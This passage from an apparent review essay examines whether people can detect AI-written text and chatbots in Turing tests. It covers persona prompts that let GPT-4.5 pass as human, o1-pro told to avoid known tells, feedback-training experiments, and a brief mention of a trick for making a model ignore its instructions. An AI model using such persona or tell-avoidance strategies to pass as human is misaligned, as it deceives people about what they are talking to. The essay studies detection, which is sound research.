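But developers regularly replace their systems, so judges may learn to recognise one version just before they meet the next. Biederman and Shiffrar's second example illustrates the problem. They compared seven tanks from NATO and the Warsaw Pact and pointed out that only the Warsaw Pact tanks had a turret with a completely rounded rear. A reader could sort all seven with this rule, but it would fail if NATO built a tank with that kind of turret or the Warsaw Pact built one without it. The rule for sexing chicks doesn't have this problem, because chick anatomy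 stays the same. If successive AI systems share the features that give them away, judges can keep using what they learned from earlier ones. If they don't, judges may learn to detect a system that once passed while the newest one still passes, and those who rely on outdated signs may even do worse than beginners.

Chatbot users have one advantage over the art experts of the 1930s, who had no picture they knew to be a van Meegeren forgery. Users know that a chatbot's answers are AI writing, so they have correctly labeled examples of it. They can be less sure which texts are human. When readers mistake an AI text for a human one, it can influence their idea of how people write, much as each accepted forgery influenced the experts' idea of Vermeer. Human writing can also change, whereas Vermeer had been dead for more than 250 years when van Meegeren imitated him. People who read AI text may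 adopt some of its phrases, which would make those phrases less useful for identifying AI writing.

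## Live conversation tests with lay judges

The best-known cases of AI systems passing for human come from short text chats with judges with no special training. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026) reports 1,023 such games. Jones and Bergen released the first results in March 2025 and published the full version, which adds a longer test, in May 2026.

### Five minutes with two strangers

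Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at UC San Diego, with an average age of 21. They also recruited 158 people, with an average age of 39, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played four rounds as interrogator and four as human witness. The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side, one with a human and one with an AI, and had five minutes to decide which was the human. A typical round contained eight messages.

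The two main candidates were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. Each played with and without a prompt to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The no-persona prompt contained only the rules, some recent news, and a statement that the model was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human. GPT-4o without a persona and ELIZA served as comparisons. The table shows the win rates of all six AI witnesses.

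| AI witness | Student judges | Prolific judges | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Bergen remarks in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out how to do so. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts and seven models, so the passing result applies to the model combined with a prompt that people selected for the purpose.

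The results also depended on who the judges were. Every AI witness did worse with students than with Prolific workers. Across all games, students picked the human 61% of the time and Prolific workers 47%. Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50% while ELIZA's is. By that standard, GPT-4.5 without a persona passed with Prolific workers but failed with students.

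Shared knowledge may have helped the students, since they could ask each other about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. They also asked more questions about logic and maths, but they did better than the Prolific workers with almost every kind of question. The difference may also be partly due to the students' human witnesses, who were students too and may have been easier for other students to recognise as human.

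### Fifteen minutes

Five minutes is short for two conversations, so Jones and Bergen recruited another 205 people on Prolific and made every game last 15 minutes. They played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. GPT-5 replaced the withdrawn GPT-4.5 and had the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59.3% of its games, LLaMa-3.1 won 55.6% and ELIZA won 16.8%. Interrogators again did no better than chance against GPT-5 or LLaMa-3.1.

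LLaMa's win rate among Prolific judges fell from 65% to 56%, even though the model, persona prompt and source of judges were the same as before. ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as either of these about one time in ten. If the falls are real, they could come from the extra time or from something people learned about AI in the months between the experiments. Within the 15-minute games, interrogators who exchanged more messages were no more accurate, which is some evidence against the first explanation, but the experiment can't separate the two.

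### What the judges asked

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of the games. Only 12% of games included the questions about knowledge and reasoning that Turing had imagined. The few interrogators who typed something bizarre or tried a known trick for making a language model ignore its instructions were the most accurate. Jones and Bergen can't tell whether these methods worked or whether more skilful interrogators happened to use them.

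Questions about human experiences were among the least successful, although they had seemed useful in an earlier experiment. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, had 402 Prolific workers each play one two-party game with GPT-4, GPT-3.5, ELIZA or a human. Those who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time, compared with about 60% for all the judges. Later models may have become better at answering such questions, since their training text contains many descriptions of love or the feel of wind on the face. The two experiments used different formats, so the comparison is only weak evidence that a question which exposes one generation of systems may fail against the next.

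Many judges could not explain their verdicts and wrote things like "can just tell". Others gave plausible reasons, but the same trait could support either verdict. In the 2024 experiment, judges often called a witness human because it wrote informally, while others called a witness an AI because it was too informal or seemed to be forcing a persona.

In the three-party games, neither self-reported knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use consistently predicted accuracy. Jones and Bergen found the same in 2024. These questions are a rather crude measure of familiarity. Someone who uses a chatbot for work every day has mostly seen its usual polite prose and may never have talked to one pretending to be a moody teenager. Experienced readers of AI-written articles are a different group and may do much better.

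### Whether judges improved with practice

The three-party experiment gave judges little chance to learn. Each person interrogated only four times, met a different AI witness each time, and did not find out after a game whether their verdict was right. Accuracy was related to the number of games an interrogator had completed in the Prolific group, but the students showed no significant effect. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, describe the Prolific result as a fall in accuracy and treat it as a sign of a flaw in the design, but Jones and Bergen don't state in the article whether accuracy rose or fell. The result is therefore a poor basis for any claim about learning.

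The students who each read 50 transcripts for Rathi and colleagues had more practice but also got no feedback, and they did not improve. They were 60% accurate, compared with 64% for the live judges. In an earlier experiment, reported in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), readers were about 16 percentage points less accurate than live judges, but the two groups came from different populations. Rathi and colleagues drew both groups from the same student pool, which may explain why their gap was much smaller.

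Being able to ask questions helps surprisingly little. Rathi and colleagues suggest that judges may not know which questions to ask, or that current systems may answer too well for questions to expose them. The amount of small talk in the three-party games makes the first explanation plausible. If it's right, live judges could improve a lot.

The best evidence that judges improve with practice comes from *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), which analysed 4,730 two-party games from a public website where anybody could play as often as they liked. Accuracy rose with the number of games a person had played, for both human and AI witnesses. People who knew something about language models also did better than those who knew nothing. Under the same website's 2024 rules, players would learn the witness's identity after each round, so the earlier players probably got this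 feedback too.

Jones and Bergen give pass rates for all games and for each player's first game. Subtracting the first games from the total gives approximate rates for the later games.

| Witness | Called human in first games | Called human in later games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, most successful prompt | 51% of 709 | about 43% of 146 |
| GPT-4, next most frequently used prompt | 43% of 87 | about 28% of 359 |
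| ELIZA | 15% of 39 | about 24% of 132 |
| Humans | 63% of 308 | about 68% of 485 |

GPT-4 passed less often with experienced players under both of these prompts, while humans passed slightly more often, so the players hadn't just become more suspicious of everyone. Decay would produce this pattern, and it appeared within a few games. But nearly half of the players stopped after one game, and those who continued may have been better judges from the start. The researchers' statistical model accounted for differences between players, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Two less frequently used GPT-4 prompts did slightly better in later games than in first games, though each had fewer than 60 later games.

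### Why other researchers caught the machine

In two other three-party experiments, interrogators identified the AI in at least 90% of the games. Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría ran ten seven-minute games over WhatsApp, and interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine. Guessing would produce exactly nine correct answers about 1% of the time, so these judges were almost certainly not just guessing, but ten games are too few to show how often other judges would identify the AI. In an experiment by Temtsin and colleagues, interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games without a time limit.

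Temtsin and colleagues also ran the game that Turing used as his standard, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Interrogators identified the woman in only 16 of 37 games (43%), so they were wrong more than half the time when the impostor was a man. They were almost never wrong when the impostor was GPT-4-Turbo, so it failed by Turing's original standard, which most other experimenters don't measure.

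Differences in models and prompts probably explain most of the gap between GPT-4.5, which judges caught in 27% of games, and GPT-4-Turbo, which they caught in 97%. The closest match to GPT-4-Turbo in the San Diego games was GPT-4o without a persona, and students there caught it 83% of the time. Temtsin and colleagues did tell their model to be a student at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, where they ran the experiment, but they also told it to use formal language with frequent grammatical errors. Too much formality is one of the most common reasons judges give for calling a witness an AI, so this character may have been less convincing than a teenager who uses slang.

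That leaves perhaps 14 percentage points to be explained by the judges and the set-up. Temtsin and colleagues emphasise the length of the games. Their interrogators took about 14 minutes on average, and they point out that the modern models' win rates were closer to 50% in the 15-minute San Diego games than GPT-4.5's had been in the short ones. However, longer games in their own experiment did not produce significantly more correct verdicts, and interrogators in San Diego's longer games still did not beat chance, so time is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

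Other features of the New Zealand experiment may have mattered more. Interrogators sat in a supervised room, practised with the chat program first and played only once. Most were probably more attentive than someone doing paid tasks at home. They could also ask about a campus that the human witness knew and the model didn't. GPT-4-Turbo's prompt included an instruction to wait before answering, which a language model can't follow by itself. Unless the chat program added a delay, as Jones and Bergen's did, fast replies could have shown interrogators which witness was the model.

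Rahimov and colleagues tried to measure the effect of the set-up by putting the same small model, Llama 3.2 1B, through an easy test and a strict one. In the easy test, people on the crowdworking site Amazon Mechanical Turk chatted with one partner for two minutes. In the strict test, they chatted for five minutes with a human and the AI at once, had to pass a quiz on the instructions, and earned a bonus for correctly telling the human from the AI. The human witness earned the same bonus, so both people had a reason to cooperate.

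| Prompt | Easy test: AI identified | Strict test: AI identified |
|---|---|---|
| No special prompt | 28 of 41 (68%) | 27 of 29 (93%) |
| Prompt to act human | 18 of 41 (44%) | 22 of 31 (71%) |

The stricter test seems to help judges a lot, but the comparison is flawed because the partner in the easy test was always the AI. A judge who called every partner an AI would have scored 100%, and one who called every partner human would have scored 0%, so the result depends heavily on how suspicious the judges were. In the strict test, guessing gives 50% regardless of suspicion. Rahimov and colleagues also changed the time, the quiz and the payment together, so their results can't show which change helped.

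The strict test still shows that a persona prompt does not make every model pass. A human-like prompt lowered the detection rate from 93% to 71%, well above the 44% for a much larger LLaMa model with a persona in the San Diego games.

### Passes that people later discounted

Most researchers no longer count Eugene Goostman's 33% result in 2014 as a pass because they object to the pass mark and to the choice of a 13-year-old boy as the character. These objections were as valid on the day of the contest as they are now, so the change has little to do with judges getting better.

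PARRY, a program that Kenneth Colby and colleagues tested in 1972, also played a character who could be expected to talk oddly, a patient with paranoia. Jones and Bergen group it with ELIZA as a program that produced prepared replies by matching patterns. In 2024 they wrote that no controlled experiment before theirs had shown a machine passing, which excludes both PARRY and Goostman. Here too, the standard for a pass changed, and the old programs could be discounted without a new panel of judges.

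The objection about characters also applies to recent passes. Temtsin and colleagues compare Goostman with the character described in Jones and Bergen's prompt for GPT-4 in two-party tests, who was young, sassy, bad at maths and not very knowledgeable. A vague answer from such a person gives a judge little reason for suspicion. Jones and Bergen reply that in a three-party game the AI has to seem more human than a real person, so a character that excuses weak answers can't by itself explain a high win rate. This is a fair answer to the claim that the judges were just lenient. But the real people hadn't been told to play an introverted 19-year-old, as the model had, and Jones and Bergen accept that they might have done as well as the model with the same instructions.

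### Retesting the same system

Testing the same system again with new judges a few years later would show whether judges in general have learned. ELIZA is the only AI witness that has been retested in roughly this way. Jones and Bergen used the same Python version in all their live tests from 2023 on, always with the script in which ELIZA plays a psychotherapist.

Its pass rates and win rates are not directly comparable, but a simple model can convert one into the other. Suppose that every witness makes an impression of being more or less human, which varies from game to game along a normal curve with the same spread for humans and AIs. In a two-party game, the judge says "human" if the impression is strong enough. In a three-party game, the judge picks the witness who makes the stronger impression. Then

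expected win rate = Φ[(z(AI pass rate) − z(human pass rate)) / √2]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and z is the reverse of Φ. The √2 is there because the difference between two impressions varies more than a single impression does. In 2024, judges called ELIZA human 22% of the time and real humans 67% of the time. This gives (−0.77 − 0.44)/√2 = −0.86, or an expected win rate of about 20%.

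| Year published and judges | Format | ELIZA called human | Humans called human | Win rate of ELIZA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, public website | Two-party | 22% | 66% | about 20% (converted) |
| 2024, Prolific | Two-party | 22% | 67% | about 20% (converted) |
| 2025, students | Three-party, 5 minutes | – | – | 18% |
| 2025, Prolific | Three-party, 5 minutes | – | – | 27% |
| 2026, Prolific | Three-party, 15 minutes | – | – | 17% |

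There is no clear trend. The students who read transcripts for Rathi and colleagues did better, calling ELIZA human only 12% of the time, which corresponds to a win rate of about 10%. But they were reading finished conversations, and the later live judges did not do as well.

ELIZA's win rate may hold up as people learn about AI, despite the program's age and obvious faults, because they are learning about a very different kind of AI. Some judges on the public website thought that ELIZA was "too bad" to be a current AI model. In the three-party games, one judge picked it as the human because "I don't think AI would be so rude". A judge who knows that chatbots are helpful and talkative is more likely to recognise GPT-4o than ELIZA. ELIZA's steady results therefore don't show that judges have learned nothing about modern systems.

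Modern systems are harder to retest. GPT-4 had nearly the same prompt on the public website and in the 2024 Prolific experiment, with pass rates of 49.7% and 54%. The conversion gives win rates of about 38% and 40%, so there was no sign of a decline over those months. These figures also show that judges could distinguish GPT-4 from a human, despite the title of the 2024 paper. They called GPT-4 an AI in 46% of its games and humans an AI in 33% of theirs, so they would be right 56.5% of the time on an even mix. Jones and Bergen themselves found the difference between GPT-4 and humans statistically significant.

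LLaMa-3.1 is the other case, with its uncertain fall from 65% to 56% when the games became longer. Its weights are public, so researchers can run the same model again in five years, which they can't do with GPT-4.5. But they would have to decide whether to update the prompt. Jones and Bergen's prompts contain recent news, and the one for GPT-4 lists some dated slang to avoid. With the old prompt, the model might fail because it lacked current news, but updating the prompt would mean testing a slightly different system.

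If years of exposure had simply made people more suspicious, they should also mistake more humans for AIs. Jones and Bergen expect this as AI systems improve, but the results so far don't clearly show it. In a large 2023 online game with two-minute chats, players recognised humans as human 73% of the time. The figure was 66% on Jones and Bergen's website, 67% on Prolific in 2024, and 71% for the live student judges in 2025. These groups differ too much for such small changes to show a trend.

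The live tests provide good evidence that tests have become stricter, and some evidence that individual judges improve with repeated play. They don't yet show that the public has become better at recognising a particular modern system. Few experiments could have shown this, because most lasted an hour or less for each judge and the systems became unavailable soon afterwards.

Jones and Bergen expect results to change. They call the Turing test "not a static evaluation", because it measures how well a witness fits people's current ideas about humans and machines. They suggest testing whether judges can learn to detect AI systems by practising with feedback.

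## Experienced and inexperienced readers of AI text

In the live tests, frequent chatbot users were no better at recognising an AI than other people. Reading studies suggest that people who regularly write and edit with AI do much better. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) compared five such people with four others. The four were fooled by the articles about half the time, while the five hardly ever were.

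### Nine readers and 300 articles

Russell and colleagues collected 150 articles, mostly under 1,000 words, from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*. They had a language model write its own version of each article from the title, subtitle, publication and approximate length. Freelancers hired through Upwork read the articles in batches of 60, half human and half AI, without the titles, which would have shown which articles were paired. For each article, they judged whether a human or an AI wrote it, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote a paragraph explaining their decision. They were not told which of their judgments were correct.

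All nine people read the first batch, for which GPT-4o had written the AI articles. The four who had never used a language model or didn't use one for writing caught 56.7% of the AI articles but also flagged about half of the human ones, so they did only slightly better than guessing. The other five, who often used language models for writing and editing, caught 92.7% of the AI articles and rarely flagged a human one.

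The paper's false positive rates differ slightly between its summary table, which lists 51.7% for inexperienced readers and 4.0% for experienced ones, and its text, which gives 52.5% and 3.3%. Each difference is a single verdict, out of 120 for the inexperienced readers and 150 for the experienced ones. The experienced readers' individual scores average 3.3%, matching the text.

Inexperienced readers could therefore barely distinguish GPT-4o's articles from human ones, while experienced readers recognised them easily. The gap between the experienced readers' two rates implies a total variation distance of roughly 0.9 between the two kinds of article. Almost all of this difference was available to the inexperienced readers, but they used very little of it.

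The five experienced readers then judged the other four batches. By majority vote, they missed one of the 150 AI articles and flagged none of the 150 human ones as AI. The missed article was about the search for a hidden planet. The three readers who paid most attention to vocabulary and sentence structure didn't find enough evidence in it to call it AI.

### Confident and wrong

The inexperienced readers rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average, not far below the experienced readers' 4.39. The inexperienced readers' rules were plausible but didn't separate human-written articles from AI-generated ones. They took any fancy or unusual word as a sign of AI. They expected people to write more grammatically than machines, although people make more grammatical errors. They also took a neutral tone as a sign of AI, but Associated Press reporters write in a neutral tone too.

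Readers can find something that fits rules like these in almost any article, and without feedback they never learn that the rules fail. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people who got no feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most confident. Readers may also confuse who wrote a text with whether it is true. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants recognised 58.6% of false AI news texts as AI but only 44.6% of truthful ones.

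The experienced readers knew which words AI systems overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". Vocabulary came up in 53% of their explanations, and sentence structure, such as always listing exactly three things, came up in 36%. They also noticed that every expert quoted in an AI article seemed to talk the same way, and that human reporters repeat "says" where AI systems use substitutes such as "notes" and "explains".

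One reader noticed that the AI articles kept quoting people called Emily or Sarah. At least one of these names appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of those by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but none of the other four readers noticed. Anyone could learn this tell from a single sentence, much as beginners learned to sex chicks from a one-page sheet. But the tell would not have helped for long, because OpenAI's next model, o1-pro, tended to use the names of real people.

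### A new model

OpenAI released o1 during the experiment, so none of the readers had seen a model of this kind before. The table compares the five experienced readers' average with their majority vote and with the reader who had the most trouble.

| Source of the AI articles | AI articles caught, average reader | Human articles flagged, average reader | AI articles caught by majority vote | AI articles caught by the weakest reader |
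|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 3% | 100% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95% | 4% | 100% | 93% |
| o1-pro | 79% | 3% | 97% | 17% |
| o1-pro, told to avoid known tells | 74% | 7% | 100% | 0% |

Four of the five experienced readers did about as well with o1-pro as before. The fifth had caught more than 90% of the AI articles in the first three batches, but caught only 16.7% of those by o1-pro and none in the last batch. This reader treated contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually" as signs of a human writer. That worked while the models wrote formally, but o1-pro used such language too. On human and AI articles together, this reader's accuracy fell to 58% and then 48%, about the same as that of inexperienced readers.

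Another reader had trouble with Claude, identifying 80% of its articles and mistaking 30% of the human-written articles in the same batch for AI text. This reader relied heavily on vocabulary and had used only ChatGPT, which tends to use somewhat different words from Claude. But three others who had never used Claude identified at least 96.7% of its articles, so much of what people learn from one company's system can carry over to another's.

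Most of these failures don't show in the majority vote, because the readers looked for different things and what one of them missed seldom decided the outcome. The figures for single readers are a better guide to how an editor would do when reading a submission alone. The readers did notice that the task had become harder. Their average confidence fell from about 4.4 in the first three batches to 4.2 with o1-pro, and in the last batch they gave 15% of their verdicts the lowest possible confidence rating.

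### How the experts were found

The comparison began with a pilot study of five people, in which only one did well, a freelancer who edited AI-written text every day. Russell and colleagues then recruited ten more people who had edited such text, often used language models and had a professional background in writing or editing. They first judged five articles that most of the original readers had got wrong. Five of the ten got at least four right, and four of those five then reached the required 90% on the whole first batch.

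The researchers therefore chose the experienced group partly for its high score on the same batch they used to compare it with the inexperienced group. This can make people look better than they are. Here it probably made little difference, because the five readers did equally well on new articles by Claude and on the paraphrased ones.

The selection matters more for judging how common the skill is. Counting the pilot, five of the eleven people who edited AI text qualified as experts, and none of the four who didn't edit it qualified. If experience made no difference, all five experts would still come from the larger group about 15% of the time. This calculation probably understates the evidence that experience helps, since some of the rejected recruits might have passed the full test, and the four inexperienced readers scored far below 90%. Still, these results don't show that most people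 who edit AI text can do what these five did.

The backgrounds of the four inexperienced readers help rule out some other explanations. One was a writer, another was an English tutor who also worked as a copywriter and author, and a third did transcription and editing, so working with words was evidently not enough. The fourth worked in finance and operations and used language models every day, though not for writing, so daily use was not enough for that person either. Someone who asks a chatbot for a formula only needs to check whether it works, whereas an editor has to pay attention to the wording. This explanation would fit the experiments on perceptual learning, in which people learned to notice the differences they had to use. But with only one daily user in the group, the explanation is only a reasonable guess.

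### Surgeons, lecturers and clinicians

In most studies, other readers did much worse. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026 that asked people to recognise AI-generated text, images or voices. In 17 of them, the researchers doubted that people could do better than chance, and in six they concluded that people could. Many of the text studies tested professionals on material from their own field, as the table shows.

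| Readers | Number | Texts | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oral and maxillofacial surgeons | 20 | Full research papers in their field | 54% |
| Medical school admissions readers | 17 | Personal statements | 56% |
| University lecturers | 63 | Excerpts resembling German theses | 57% of AI texts, 64% of human texts |
| Students training as teachers | 60 | School essays | 49.9% |
| Psychologists and psychotherapists | 45 | Answers to readers' mental-health questions | Not above chance |
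| Raters for a physical therapy programme | 2 | Personal statements | 97% and 99% |

The two physical therapy raters are an exception, and they also agreed with each other almost perfectly. Familiarity with personal statements can't fully explain their accuracy, because the 17 medical school readers had it too and were right only 56% of the time. In *Can ChatGPT Fool the Match?*, two surgeons judged 22 personal statements for training posts in plastic surgery and classified 73% and 59% of them correctly. The physical therapy raters may have known more about AI writing, or the AI statements they read may have been easier to spot.

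Two other exceptions are weaker evidence than their scores suggest. Two expert poets both picked out an AI-generated poem, but two correct answers could easily be luck. In a study of text conversations with 21 women, accuracy was 85% among those who knew that their partner might be an AI and 52% among those who did not. That difference concerns whether the women were looking for an AI, not how well they knew AI writing.

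Ramos counts only two of the 24 results for text as clearly above chance. This standard is too strict because the calculation uses the number of readers as the sample size, as if each person had judged a single text. The two physical therapy raters averaged 98%, but this method gives them a 95% confidence interval of about 33% to 100%, so they don't count as better than chance. The method hardly affects the main finding, since most groups of professionals had low average scores anyway.

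The review also has gaps. Ramos searched one database and screened only the first 1,200 of 22,541 results, and the experiment by Russell and colleagues is not among the 30 studies. The table of included studies describes readers mostly by their occupation, age or language, so we can't tell from it whether the few who succeeded had read more AI text than the others.

Ramos takes the results to suggest that people have not become better at recognising AI content, or not quickly enough to keep up with the systems. These two possibilities have different consequences for decay. If readers have improved but newer systems are harder to recognise, accuracy could stay near 50% from year to year while any given system fools fewer people over time.

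### Larger panels and newer models

*TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala et al., 2026) tested 214 people on 500 texts from ten genres, half of them written by AI. The participants were right about 59% of the time, clearly better than chance but far below the experienced readers. They gave an average of about 37 usable verdicts each, but improved by only 0.1–0.2% with practice. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six earlier experiments in which 4,600 people were right only 50–52% of the time about AI-written self-descriptions. The difference doesn't necessarily show that people have improved, because the texts and models were different, and *TURING* found that accuracy depends on both the genre and the model.

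*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), an even larger study, found no detectable difference between ratings of AI and human texts. Its 1,054 participants rated short news texts on a scale from certainly machine to certainly human, and the average ratings for the two groups of texts were almost the same. However, about 98% of the texts were AI-written, so probably fewer than 50 of the 2,318 ratings were of human texts. That sample is large enough to show that the average participant was not good at the task, but too small to distinguish guessing from, say, 55% accuracy. The models were also fairly old, the newest being GPT-4o.

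People who said they were familiar with fake news were more accurate in this study, with a correlation of 0.35. Experience may have helped them, but because nearly every text was AI-written, they could simply have been more suspicious. The same problem affects the rise in accuracy that Loth and colleagues saw over the first 15 to 20 texts.

*Confidence without consensus?* (Hack, Resnik and colleagues, 2026) is a small but careful study of newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote a new abstract for each of 15 published urology papers, based on the paper's main text. Eight urologists judged all 60 abstracts, including the 15 originals. They recognised 62.4% of the human abstracts and called the rest AI. The last column of the table shows how accurate they would be on an even mix of human abstracts and abstracts by one model.

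| Source of the AI abstracts | Called AI | Accuracy on an even mix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.9% | 56.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 51.2% |

The urologists' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. They also agreed with one another no more often than they would by chance, so they apparently shared no cue, and a majority vote would have helped them little. Hack and colleagues asked them how often they used language models, but eight people are too few to show whether it mattered.

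The urology study is compatible with the results of Russell and colleagues. Abstracts have a fixed structure and little room for the invented quotations and cheerful endings that help readers recognize AI articles, and the urologists weren't chosen for their experience with AI writing. Neither study shows how well experienced readers would recognize text from 2026 models.

### Knowing the subject and knowing the writer

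The low scores of surgeons and therapists suggest that knowing a subject doesn't help much in spotting AI text. Doru, Maier and colleagues tested this more directly in 2023 (*Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, 2025). They gave 22 medical experts and 13 humanities scholars two pairs of German essays on medical topics. Each pair had one essay by a medical student and one by GPT-3.5, and the reader had to say which was which.

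The medical experts correctly identified ChatGPT's essay in 31 of 43 cases (72%), and the humanities scholars did so in 17 of 26 (65%). This difference could easily be due to chance, but with so few readers, a fairly large advantage for the medical experts is also possible. The reasons people gave are more informative. They cited repetition, redundancy and coherence much more often about the essay they took for ChatGPT's than about the one they took for the student's. Factual errors had little effect on whether they were right. Doctors are better at finding medical errors, but students make such errors too, so finding one doesn't show that ChatGPT wrote the essay.

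The overall score of 70% may look like evidence that people can recognise AI writing without much exposure to it, since 60% of these readers had never used ChatGPT. But choosing between two texts is easier than judging one. Under the same normal-curve model that converted ELIZA's pass rates into win rates,

accuracy on single texts = Φ[z(accuracy on pairs) / √2]

so 70% on pairs corresponds to about 64% on single texts. That is still better than most of the professionals in Ramos's review, perhaps because GPT-3.5 was a weaker writer or because the essays were longer.

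*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of experienced readers, tested 19 people who study or work with language models, each in their native language. Their average accuracy was 87.6% across nine languages and nearly 9,000 examples. Most of the tasks used pairs, so the same correction gives perhaps 79% on single texts. In some tasks the readers also saw a few examples first, but their accuracy is still much higher than the usual result for lay readers or for specialists in other subjects. Five readers who compared human and GPT-4o answers from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, all scored at least 99%.

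These readers also had clear failures. One scored 50.1% on tweets in Arabic dialects, and another scored 50.7% on Vietnamese Wikipedia articles, even with pairs to compare. Wang and colleagues point out that tweets are short and that language models learn from large amounts of Wikipedia text. In these two cases, experienced readers may have had very little difference to find.

### Evidence against the exposure explanation

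Some groups that should be familiar with AI have done badly or unevenly at recognising its output. Wang and colleagues list an earlier experiment with six frequent users of language models, whose accuracy on Reddit posts and scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5 ranged from 41% to 94%. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a survey in which peer reviewers in human-computer interaction, a field where many people probably use chatbots, were not significantly better than chance at judging abstracts. In one image study that Ramos reviewed, people who used AI tools were no better at recognising AI images. The humanities scholars in the German study were more likely than the medical experts to have tried ChatGPT but did no better, although in mid-2023 they could have had only a few months of experience with it.

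None of these results refutes the explanation, because the studies measured exposure in different ways. Trying ChatGPT a few times, generating pictures and correcting AI prose for a living probably teach different things. But we risk rescuing the explanation by deciding afterwards which kind of exposure counts. Russell and colleagues began to look for people who edit AI text after one such person did well in their pilot. Their later recruits tested the idea to some extent, and six of the ten did not qualify.

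Subject expertise alone does little to help people recognize AI text. Close work with AI prose seems to help some people a great deal, at least with longer texts and with models that write like the ones they know. By early 2025, GPT-4o's articles no longer passed as human with these readers, though the same articles still passed with people who lacked the experience. A fixed set of articles should therefore fool a smaller share of readers as more people work closely with AI prose. The 2026 results give no sign that ordinary chatbot use has already had this effect on the general public.

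The readers in all these studies had also chosen how much AI text to read. People who notice style easily may be more likely to become editors, in which case some of their advantage existed before they saw a chatbot's output. An experimenter can rule out this explanation by randomly choosing which people with no special experience get practice.

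## Experiments that train people to detect AI output

Random assignment splits talented readers roughly equally between the group that practices and the group that doesn't. If the practice group then does better by more than luck would explain, the practice must be the reason.

Comparing the same people before and after training is less convincing, because they may improve just by getting used to the task. Measuring that effect requires a second group that takes both tests without training. Training may also just make people more likely to call any text AI-generated. Experimenters can check for this by reporting both the true and false positive rates, or keep it from affecting scores by showing a human text and an AI text side by side and making the reader choose which is AI.

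### Seventeen pairs of Czech texts

*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* describes an experiment of this kind that Jiří Milička, Anna Marklová and colleagues ran in early 2025. They gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of each text in a collection of Czech writing, ranging from fiction to blogs, and asked it to continue in the same style. They then paired about 100 words of GPT-4o's continuation with about 100 words of the human author's. In one of GPT-4o's passages, a mushroom expert says that he loves mushrooms, then that he loves their smell, shape and colours, then that he loves how they come up after rain. The human passage paired with it is about an orchestra conductor who closes his eyes while he waves his arms.

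The 254 participants were native Czech speakers with an average age of 24. Each read 17 randomly chosen pairs of texts and said which text was easier to read, which one a human had written, and how confident they were on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants were randomly assigned either to see the right answer after every pair or to get their results only at the end. Neither group was told what to look for.

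Readers with feedback judged 65.1% of the pairs correctly, and readers without it judged 55.4% correctly. The 95% confidence intervals, 62.4–67.8% and 52.0–58.7%, don't overlap. These scores correspond to about 61% and 54% on single texts, using the same conversion as for the German essays earlier. Accuracy rose over the session in the group with feedback. In the other group it fell very slightly, by an amount consistent with chance.

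If feedback had only made people try harder, without teaching them anything, it would be hard to explain why their accuracy kept rising during the session, or why they partly gave up a false belief about readability. Both groups found GPT-4o's text easier to read in about 70% of pairs, yet they tended to assume that the easier text was the human one. When the human text was the easier one, the odds of a correct answer were about eight times as high without feedback, but only about three times as high with it.

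This false belief may also explain why accuracy fell as confidence rose among people without feedback. Those who chose the highest confidence rating were right less than half the time. A few people in this group were wrong about most of their pairs, whereas nobody in the group with feedback stayed consistently wrong. The two groups were about equally confident, averaging 4.2 and 4.3 on the seven-point scale.

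Milička and colleagues conclude that feedback also made confidence a better guide to accuracy. Their graph supports this at the top of the scale, but in their statistical model, the relation between confidence and accuracy in the feedback group could still be due to chance. A safer conclusion is that feedback stopped confidence from being misleading.

It is less clear what the readers learned to look for. Those without feedback did better when GPT-4o's text was more formal and static than the human text, as they apparently expected AI writing to be. With feedback, these differences mattered much less, and only one of the eight dimensions of style measured still barely predicted accuracy. The mushroom passage suggests that repetition may have been a clue. The researchers used a setting that makes a model choose the most probable next word almost every time, which often leads to repetitive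 text. Some readers may therefore have learned to spot a side effect of this setting, which would help them less with ordinary chatbot answers.

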